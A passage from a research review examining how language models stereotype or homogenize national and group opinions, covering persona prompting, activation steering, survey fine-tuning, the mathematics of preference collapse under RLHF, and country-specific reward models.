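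Each persona combined an opinion with a political leaning, a race (Black or White) or a gender (male or female). Seven models wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the given opinion or its opposite. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the opinion in the prompt.

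| Subject | No group named | Opinion common in the group | Opinion unusual in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three subjects, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the opinion specified in the prompt if it was unusual for the group. Naming a group that typically holds the opinion made almost no difference, but naming one that typically doesn't hold it led the models, in some cases, to write the opposite.

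Some failures may not be stereotypes. The prompt asked for statements that the persona would agree with and others wouldn't, so a statement about the liberal side of a liberal hawk could fairly answer half of the description. But the description included the person's actual view, so a statement of the opposite view can't be excused as a reasonable guess about a typical liberal.

The models trained on human feedback expressed the requested opinion 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for models trained only on example answers. But their statements were less varied, with semantic diversity up to 58.2% lower.

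Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's survey answers predict what it will write. They asked each model the original multiple-choice question without a persona, then checked whether it was easier to steer towards the opinion it had chosen. This was true in 51.5% of cases, barely more than chance. A model's default opinion is therefore a poor guide to which views it can express for someone else. The comparison doesn't show whether survey answers given under a persona would predict what the model writes under that persona.

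Lutz and colleagues had models write text and answer survey questions under the same personas. The two models whose text had the lowest semantic diversity, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, also gave survey answers that were, on average, further from the real distributions than random answers would have been. Llama-3.3-70B was good at picking the majority's answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999.

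## Experiments with other prompts, richer personas and survey training

Researchers have tested several ways to make a model's answers less stereotyped, and most correct one error but leave another. Calibrating answers against survey data restores disagreement within a country but doesn't change the gaps between countries. Training on survey results brings answers closer to people's but leaves the countries too similar. Because these experiments change one part of the set-up at a time, they also help show where the errors come from.

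### Naming a country, implying it and steering towards it

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about pumpkins to show that a model can have local knowledge and still not apply it when only the language of the prompt indicates the country. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green.

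In one experiment, seven models answered questions that each had one American and one local answer, such as whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is whiskey or rakı. An English prompt beginning "I live in Turkey" usually produced the local answer at least ten percentage points more often than the same question in Turkish with no country named. The results for French, Russian and Bengali were similar. Putting one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question greatly reduced the difference.

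Naming the user's country in the prompt also made longer texts more alike. Five models responded 30 times to each of 24 writing prompts, which included a bedtime story and a recipe for a local dish. The average similarity between a model's texts rose clearly in four models, for example from 0.333 to 0.359 in Gemma 2 27B, but barely in GPT-4o. The prompt named the country only as the place where the user lived and included no request for anything typical, so a model can lose variety even when it isn't asked to answer as an average person.

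Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to give Gemma 2 9B the country without mentioning it in the prompt. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that named the country, subtracted the average for the same prompts without it, and so obtained a steering vector $v$. As the model wrote, they changed its activations $h$ at one layer to

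$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. GPT-4o then read pairs of texts and judged which relied more on stereotypes and which was more faithful to the culture. In the table, a higher score for stereotypes or faithfulness means that GPT-4o chose texts of that kind more often.

| Language | Similarity, no country | Similarity, named | Similarity, steered | Stereotypes, named | Stereotypes, steered | Faithfulness, named | Faithfulness, steered |
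|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.456 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.306 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.103 | 0.267 | 0.200 |

In all five languages, steered texts were more varied than texts from prompts that named the country. They were also less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But many of these differences are small, and the margins of error for the two methods are clearly separate only for stereotypes in English and faithfulness in Bengali.

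Part of steering's advantage may come from steered texts containing less local material. Texts written with no country named had almost no stereotypes (scores of 0.011 or less), because a story with no particular setting can't misrepresent a place, but they were also the least faithful. On the questions with two answers, steering towards Turkey produced the local answer 70% of the time, compared with 91% when the prompt named Turkey and 56% when only the language implied it. Steering also sometimes produced details from the wrong place. When asked in English for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke, which is from the Levant, and the model steered towards Bangladesh described a dance from Tamil Nadu in India.

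GPT-4o's judgments may reflect the same stereotypes it was used to detect, and no readers from the five countries checked those judgments. The study is therefore better evidence that steering preserves variety than that it removes stereotypes. Steering needs no survey data, but without such data the study can't show whether the texts exaggerate real differences between countries.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, extended the method to 22 countries. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature, common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responded to olives and olive oil. For each country, the researchers averaged the strength of its features in 4,334 short statements about local culture, subtracted the average for the other countries, and steered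 the model in the resulting direction.

Two language models judged each comparison, and a disagreement between them counted as a tie. In the best configuration, which used Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a prompt that named the country in 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost in 24%. On rarity, meaning the use of less common cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it worked better when the prompt also named the country.

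The faithfulness result may partly reflect how Khanuja and colleagues chose the steering strength. For each country, they used the weakest steering that scored higher on the judges' cultural scale than naming the country did. If they tuned and tested on the same writing prompts, steering would be expected to score higher.

Rare details can be stereotypical too. Subtracting the other countries' average amplifies whatever sets a country apart, which is also how stereotypes form in Bordalo and colleagues' model. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, but they didn't measure stereotypes or variety within a country. Their results show that a model contains more information about many countries than appears in its output when the prompt only names them.

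### Personas built from people's values

Naming only a country in a prompt gives the model no information about how people there disagree. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* adds this information by building personas from real people's answers to the ten World Values Survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Each persona consists of one respondent's answers, each rewritten as a sentence beginning with "You". The model answered other questions from the survey as each persona, and the researchers averaged its answer probabilities over a sample of personas from the country.

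The experiments covered models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families on 35 questions. The countries were Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national average better than prompts that gave only the country or a demographic profile. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less often in the models' training text. Much of the improvement came with only a few personas.

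Adding nationality changed the error only modestly for value personas but substantially for demographic profiles. A person's values seem to contain much of the information that a model would otherwise have to infer from their country.

But some of the test questions are close to those used to build the personas, which makes their answers easier to predict. For example, a persona that includes how important God is in someone's life strongly suggests how important religion is to them. The method also needs individual answers from the country it simulates, so it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace one.

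It is less clear whether value personas reduce exaggeration. With only the country named, the models' answers usually stopped short of the country's position on the cultural map. Nine of the ten countries lie at the edge of the map, where a model has less room to overshoot. The lower error with value personas is therefore probably due more to answers moving further towards distinctive countries than to models exaggerating differences less.

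Value personas also gave more varied answers than country prompts, though still much less varied than people's. The researchers corrected this in a separate step. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it usually also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Their formula adds a second adjustment that keeps the average fixed:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$, $r_k$ is that answer's number on the scale, $T$ is the temperature, and $q_k$ is the corrected probability. The researchers choose $\beta$ so that the average stays the same.

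Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 60% and 20% to the answers 1 to 5 on a five-point scale. The average is 3.94 and the standard deviation is 0.77. At $T = 2$, temperature alone would lower the average to 3.66. With the second adjustment as well, the average returns to 3.94, the standard deviation rises from 0.77 to 0.99, and the share of the most common answer falls from 60% to 43%.

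After this correction, the spread of the models' answers closely matched people's. The researchers set the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, so the method doesn't require the answers it is predicting. It reduces homogenization, but by design it keeps each country's average the same, so it can't reduce an exaggerated gap between two countries' averages. It also can't help with yes/no questions, because keeping the average of two options the same also keeps their shares the same. A model that answers 90/10 for a country that splits 60/40 would stay at 90/10.

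Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, also described personas by their values. Instead of sampling real people, they combined every level of ten traits, including religiosity, trust and national pride, and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B write a character for each of the 93,312 combinations. The model also assigned each character a country, most often one in North America or Europe.

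The study then grouped the characters by continent, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and compared their answers to 36 World Values Survey questions with those of similar people. Agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, a group met the study's stricter standard for close agreement on 57% of the questions.

These scores can't show whether the characters reduced stereotyping, because there was no comparison to prompts that only name a country. Treating every combination as equally common creates variety that no real population has. Greco and colleagues suggest weighting the combinations by how often they occur, which would again require survey data. The DeepPersona profiles in Chae and colleagues' study had a similar weakness.

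### When one statement dominates a persona

A model can exaggerate a detailed persona if it treats each detail as an instruction. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested this by removing statements from political personas built from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. The study placed 500 of these personas as users on a simulated version of Twitter.

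The full personas included the person's demographics, ideology, party and vote. They also listed what the person "loves" (anything rated 90 or above on the survey's scale of 0 to 100) and "hates" (anything rated 10 or below). The researchers removed these loves and hates first, then party identification, then the vote, and kept the demographics and ideology.

With the full personas, the gap between GPT-4o mini's ratings of a persona's own party and the other party was about 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Removing the loves and hates from the personas brought the gap down to the human level. But the simulated Democrats still described all Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. These judgments softened only after the researchers removed party identification.

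In the simulated network, users with the full personas formed almost no connections across party lines. Removing the political statements also raised the share of such connections to near the 21.5% found among American state legislators on Twitter. Other models gave similar results. Removing the statements only from users' public biographies had little effect, so most of the segregation came from each model's private instructions rather than from what users could see about one another. The demographic labels stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the change.

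Adding unrelated detail didn't help. Telling half of the users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it left political polarization unchanged.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys record people's positions but often not how much they care about them. A respondent may rarely think about an opinion that their simulated counterpart applies to every post. Removing statements of such opinions can reduce exaggeration, but removing all three kinds of statement made the gap between party ratings smaller than in the survey. No version matched people on every measure. The comparison with legislators is rough because legislators are not typical Twitter users.

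For some versions of the value personas, the researchers had the model that wrote the sentences write them so that opposing homosexuality, for example, wouldn't imply conservative views in general. These personas predicted national averages better than versions without this safeguard. The same approach might stop a nationality from dominating a persona, though neither study tested this.

### Training on survey answers

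Training can teach a model how much people disagree, provided that the training data include the disagreement. Czolgowski and Iyasele's examples contained only each group's most common answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, instead trained models to match the full distribution. Their loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, was the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the human shares:

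$$L = \sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{R(o)}.$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of people who chose answer $o$ and $R(o)$ is the model's probability for it. If people split 60/40, an overconfident model that answers 90/10 has a loss of 0.31, while one that answers 50/50 has a loss of 0.02.

The training data covered 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries. The researchers tested the models on other questions, on African and middle-income countries left out of training, and on other questions in those countries. They repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country in place of the right one, to see how much the models relied on the country's name. The table shows the average similarity between the models' answers and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

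| Model | Before survey training, random country | Before survey training, right country | After survey training, random country | After survey training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna1.5-7B | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna1.5-13B | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
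| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

All seven models improved, but 47% to 90% of the gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Most models therefore learned more about how people answer surveys in general than about particular countries. They did still learn something about countries, since naming the right country instead of a random one raised similarity by at most 0.014 before training and by 0.015 to 0.037 after it.

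Survey training generalized better to new countries than to new questions. In the new African countries, similarity for Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.650 to 0.881 on questions seen in training and from 0.589 to 0.783 on new questions.

The trained models' answers still differed less between countries than people's did. The loss function may encourage this. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, a country is equally likely to split 60/40 or 40/60 on a new question. Predicting 60/40 gives an average loss of 0.041, while predicting 50/50 gives 0.020. Predicting 50/50 for every such country would make them all look alike. Survey training can therefore cause a model to understate differences between countries instead of exaggerating them, at least on topics where it has learned little about how countries differ.

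Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used the same loss function for groups within the United States. They trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and tested them on 22 groups. With the best prompt, Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.138, only moderately better than the 0.178 obtained by giving every answer the same probability. Training reduced the distance to 0.094. Two samples of real people would differ by about 0.031 by chance, so training removed roughly two fifths of the avoidable error.

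The gain carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The distance on that survey fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Suh and colleagues also report improvements for groups absent from the training data.

In both studies, the scores combine errors in the average answer with errors in the spread of answers, so they don't show exactly how much variety the training restored. Much of Cao and colleagues' gain remained even with a wrong country name, which suggests that a large part of it came from reducing overconfidence. Survey training requires far more human data than steering does. Cao and colleagues used 6,841 combinations of question and country, and Suh and colleagues' full dataset has about 70,000 combinations of question and group.

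### What chat training does to variety

Some of the variety that survey training restores may have been lost when developers turned the models into chat assistants. Cao and colleagues tested the base version of Llama3-8B, which has only been pre-trained, and the Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. Before survey training, the base model's similarity to people was 0.765 and the Instruct version's was 0.613. Survey training raised them to 0.812 and 0.823, leaving almost no difference.

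The base model probably scored higher because it spread probability over more answers, which brings a model fairly close to any divided population, rather than because it represented countries better. Replacing the right country with a random one lowered its similarity by only 0.001, compared with 0.014 for the Instruct version. Chat training seems to have made this model respond more to the country's name and put too much probability on its top answers. Together, these changes could make simulated countries look further apart even if chat training added no information about them.

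Survey training raised the base model's similarity only from 0.749 to 0.770 on new questions in countries used for training. It raised the Instruct version's similarity from 0.585 to 0.777, almost the same final level. Much of the Instruct version's larger gain may therefore have come from undoing an effect of chat training rather than from learning about public opinion.

This comparison covers two versions of one small model from 2024, but its result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models trained on human feedback write less varied statements. It can't show which stage of chat training caused the difference, because Meta trained the Instruct version on both example answers and human preferences.

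## What optimization does to divided opinion under a country-conditioned reward

A reward model can predict a country's preferences correctly and still lead to a language model whose responses reflect almost none of the disagreement in that country. The reward model scores one response at a time, so a response gets the same score whether the language model gives it to some users or to all of them. Training for a high score therefore favours whatever most people prefer. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the developers optimize.

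### From a 60% majority to 98% of the answers

In country A, which splits 60/40, an accurate reward model scores the yes response higher by $\Delta = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Suppose the starting model gives each response half the time, and let $x$ be the share of yes after training. The policy then maximizes

$$x\Delta - \beta\left[x\ln\frac{x}{0.5} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{0.5}\right].$$

The first part is the reward, which grows steadily with $x$. The second is the penalty for leaving the starting model, which gets steeper as $x$ approaches 1. The best $x$ is where one more yes gains as much reward as it costs in penalty:

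$$\frac{x}{1-x} = e^{\Delta/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For any number of responses and any starting model $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. In the two-response case, optimization raises the population's odds to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the odds stay at 1.5 and the policy outputs yes 60% of the time, matching the population. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy outputs yes 98.3% of the time. A $\beta$ of about 0.18 produces the 90/10 split used earlier as an example of strong exaggeration.

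*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for two responses and reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, if 80% of people prefer one response and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives that response 99.9999% of the time. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

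If a policy maximizes reward without any penalty, it will always give the response that most raters prefer, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point this out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. It can happen even if the reward model is perfect.

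The size of the majority also doesn't affect the result of best-of-N. If a system draws four responses from the 50/50 starting model, it returns "no" only when all four are "no", which happens one time in 16. It therefore returns "yes" 93.75% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer that answer. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-N's win rate against the starting model is nearly the highest possible for a policy at the same distance from that model. Best-of-N is therefore efficient at pleasing raters, but a win rate doesn't measure whether a minority's answer is preserved.

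### Countries that disagree and countries that agree

In country B, where the shares preferring yes and no are the reverse of A's, the policy answers yes only 1.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The table compares this pair with two other equally large countries, C, where 90% of people prefer yes, and D, where 60% do. All the policies start from 50/50.

| Source of the answers | Yes in A and B | Variance share | Yes in C and D | Variance share |
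|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% and 40% | 4% | 90% and 60% | 12% |
| Separate rewards, β = 1 | 60% and 40% | 4% | 90% and 60% | 12% |
| Separate rewards, β = 0.1 | 98.3% and 1.7% | 93% | nearly 100% and 98.3% | 0.9% |
| Separate rewards, best-of-4 | 93.75% and 6.25% | 77% | 93.75% and 93.75% | 0% |
| One pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0% | nearly 100% in both | 0% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between A and B grows from 20 percentage points to almost 97, while the gap between C and D shrinks from 30 points to less than 2. Optimization therefore exaggerates national differences where majorities disagree and nearly erases them where majorities agree. In both cases, variety within each country falls.

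The effect would therefore vary by topic. Nearly everyone considers loyalty and helpfulness very important, so models optimized for different countries would probably sound alike on them. On questions about religion or sexual morality, where the majorities in some countries hold opposite views, the models could sound like caricatures.

The pooled reward in the last row combines both countries' choices. The preferences of A and B cancel out, so neither response scores higher and the policy stays at 50/50. This preserves disagreement but removes the difference between the countries. The balance also depends on both countries supplying equal numbers of raters, because, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows, a pooled reward learns a weighted combination of the groups' preferences. If A supplied 60% of the raters, 52% of all choices would favour yes, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would say yes 69% of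 the time in both countries, although most people in B prefer no.

### What the reward model isn't told

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. In one example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students badly. The comparisons show which response more people prefer, but not how much the others need the alternative.

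In a pooled reward model, the rater's country is hidden context. A country-conditioned model is given the country, but region, religion, occupation and all other factors that divide people within a country remain hidden.

With more than two responses, the majority's favourite doesn't always get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair is equally likely to be compared, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. Suppose 55% of a country's people rank "yes" first, "it depends" second and "no" last, while the other 45% rank "it depends" first, "no" second and "yes" last. "Yes" wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. "It depends" wins only 45% against "yes" but 100% against "no", an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest score. An optimized model would say "it depends" almost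 every time, although most people prefer "yes". Without "no" among the responses, "yes" would score highest.

### How much of the starting model survives

Human stereotypes often favour distinctive opinions, but the reward favours common ones, so an accurate reward could correct a stereotype that the majority doesn't share. In the earlier test of Anthropic's model, the most common Russian answer on sex between unmarried adults was "morally acceptable" (42.1%), and about 31% answered "morally unacceptable". If Russians preferred responses that stated their own view, optimization at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds in favour of "acceptable" by about 21.

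That wouldn't be enough to correct this model. When told to answer for a Russian, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. After optimization, "unacceptable" would still be about seven times as likely as "acceptable". Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would make "acceptable" about three times as likely, but the same setting would further suppress minority views on other questions.

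The starting model can also make countries look too similar. Suppose it answers yes 90% of the time for both A and B. At $\beta = 1$, which preserved people's opinions exactly from a 50/50 start, the policy would keep much of the starting model's error, answering yes 93% of the time for A and 86% for B. The gap would be 7 points instead of 20. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ would exaggerate each country's majority, with the policy answering yes 99.8% of the time for A and 13.5% for B.

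Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open-weight models from Meta, and found that the starting model very often gave one response a far higher probability than the other. The reward model's preferences were more balanced. The researchers suspect that differences in length caused the imbalance, because each added word lowers a response's probability.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes collapse or prevents it. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. blame the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts this effect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's diversity, which keeps falling without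 it.

The formula supports the second view of where the pressure comes from, since removing the penalty raises every majority to 100%. But it also supports a narrower version of the complaint, because a single number, $\beta$, controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the starting model. Developers therefore can't have variety without the starting model's biases.

### When the majority's answer is the right one

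Collapse is a fault in a model that simulates a population, but it may not be one in an assistant meant to satisfy each user. Suppose users are satisfied only by a response that states their own view, and the assistant has no information about them except their country. In country A, always saying yes would then satisfy 60% of users, more than reproducing the 60/40 split would.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study this kind of goal. Their example has two equally common types of user who want opposite responses. Any policy that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them, while one given each user's type satisfies all of them. Countries A and B fall between these two cases, because knowing a user's country raises satisfaction only from 50% to 60%. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if a group's members largely agree on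 a favourite response, their method comes close to the best fixed mix of responses for that group.

They also tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the average satisfaction from the best fixed mix by the average satisfaction from the learned policy, so a lower ratio is better. The worst-served group had a ratio of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. These ratios measure satisfaction, so a policy can do well on them without representing the minority at all.

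In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the terms *steerable pluralism*, the ability to reflect a chosen perspective, and *distributional pluralism*, the ability to give each answer as often as a population does. They warn that steering by broad attributes risks stereotyping, and note that disagreement may remain after a model is told which population to represent. A country-conditioned reward can make a model steerable but less distributional.

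### Training that keeps the proportions

One way to prevent collapse is to replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, as Xiao and colleagues do. The policy then maximizes the average of $r(y) - \ln \pi(y)$. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which gives a 60/40 split in country A regardless of the starting model.

In practice, their first version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. This probably happened because most possible strings of words are meaningless, and rewarding variety encourages them too. A second version applied the new term only to responses that the starting model found reasonably probable. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.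 A perfect match would be 0, so much of the mismatch remained.

Slocum and colleagues instead give variety and closeness to the starting model separate weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts at 90% yes for both countries would end at 65% for A and 45% for B, which almost exactly matches the real 20-point gap. But quality declined when variety was given too much weight, and a setting between standard training and full proportionality worked best.

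They suggest that noise in their data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, and much of this disagreement may have been random error. Matching a country's proportions exactly would also reproduce its raters' mistakes, whereas some sharpening removes them.

Best-of-N also has a gentler version, described in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks a response at random, favouring high scores, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. With four draws and weights proportional to $e^{r}$, country A's system would output yes 57.5% of the time instead of 93.75%.

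In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) have the model choose an opinion before it writes. They built training data from opinion shares in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, using GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions into short dialogues. They first train the model to predict how common each opinion is in a country, then to prefer responses that express the opinion it has picked. Preferences still affect how well the model argues for an opinion, but no longer determine which opinion it expresses.

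Yao and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Standard DPO moved them further from the target distribution during training, while the new method moved them closer. The paper also reports that DPO gave minority responses lower scores than the alternatives. The growing distance from the country's real opinions is better evidence of failure than these lower scores, since an accurate reward model should also score a minority response lower.

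### Scores that record disagreement

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on comparisons that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which goal applied. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on helpfulness data alone and 77% for one trained on harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for one trained on both, a drop that revealed the hidden disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) likewise finds that reward models of this kind can identify responses on which raters disagree.

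Even when a reward model detects disagreement, training can lose it, because the range of scores still has to be turned into one number. Using the average brings back the original problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead used a very low score from the range, which penalizes responses that some raters would strongly dislike. With one of their models, the share of manipulative prompts for which the reward favoured a harmful response fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. Applied to national opinion, the same rule could favour a bland response that nobody dislikes. Countries A and B might then get identical answers, which would erase both the disagreement within each country and the difference between them.

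Conditioning on the individual avoids this. If a reward model is conditioned on each person's own preference, optimization makes each person's answer more certain, but 60% of country A's users still get yes and 40% still get no. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalized reward models and methods that adapt to a user or group from little context. The benefit depends on learning the person's own views, because a system that infers them from nationality and age is again conditioning on a group.

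A single response can also describe the disagreement, which Sorensen and colleagues call *Overton pluralism*. The model can give every user in country A the same response without hiding anyone's view if that response says that about 60% of people favour yes and 40% favour no, and explains why. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in this way. The approach works only if raters prefer such responses, and Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to like assertive ones. It also doesn't help when the task is to answer as one person or write one character.

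### Where real training differs from the calculation

The calculation assumes that the model can produce any mix of responses and that training finds the best mix. Real training often stops early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point and limits the collapse. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A reported value of 0.1 may therefore mean stronger or weaker optimization than it does in the examples.

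Real reward models are also less accurate than the one in the example. *Diverging Preferences* finds that standard reward models strongly favour one response even when raters disagree. If a model scored country A's 60/40 split as 90/10, the policy would say yes 90% of the time even at $\beta = 1$.

Real responses differ in more than the opinion they express. Suppose the no response is better written and gains 0.5 points in both countries for it, more than yes's lead of 0.41 in country A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would say yes 28% of the time in A and almost never in B, so most users in both countries would get no. Style could hide a national difference or create the appearance of one, depending on which response is better written.

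Real models have been found to give less varied answers after alignment. Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA questions to compare five starting models, from three families, with their aligned versions. For all five, the aligned versions' answers were further from those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, while the distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers is 0.26. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of reward optimization from those of fine-tuning, and none of the models had a country-conditioned reward.

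## Reward models trained for particular countries and cultures

Researchers have built only a few reward models for particular countries or cultures, and the main projects did not test whether those models score a national stereotype above an accurate answer. Their training data are still relevant, because a reward model can preserve disagreement only if the data include it. One project trained on the choices that distinguished local raters from others, and another had a language model judge responses against a single cultural norm. Both methods can remove a minority's preferences before optimization starts.

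### Separate models for seven countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used a method they call SCPO to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations, many of them on controversial topics, in which people scored responses from several language models. Two responses that a participant scored differently form a training pair. Oh and colleagues left out countries with too few participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which they took to represent majority opinion. They set aside about 15% of each country's participants for testing.

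SCPO starts from a general reward model, already trained on broad preference data. For each local pair, this model gives a probability $p$ that people would choose the response the local participant chose. The first step is a filter that keeps a pair only if $p$ is below a threshold, 0.5 in the basic version, so that only disagreements with the general model remain. The second step gives each pair a weight:

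$$W = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}\right).$$

Here $T$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the disagreement grows. At $T = 1$, a pair with $p = 0.45$ gets a weight of 0.82, one with $p = 0.2$ gets 0.25, and one with $p = 0.05$ gets 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is more likely to be a subtle cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. They then fine-tune the general model on the weighted pairs.

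The table shows how often each version picked the response that local participants preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The general model was a small model from the OpenAssistant project. "Distinctive" pairs are test pairs where the participant and the general model disagree, and "shared" pairs are the rest. The figures for shared pairs follow from the other two columns and the number of distinctive pairs in each country.

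| Training | All local pairs | Distinctive pairs | Shared pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no local training | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all local pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

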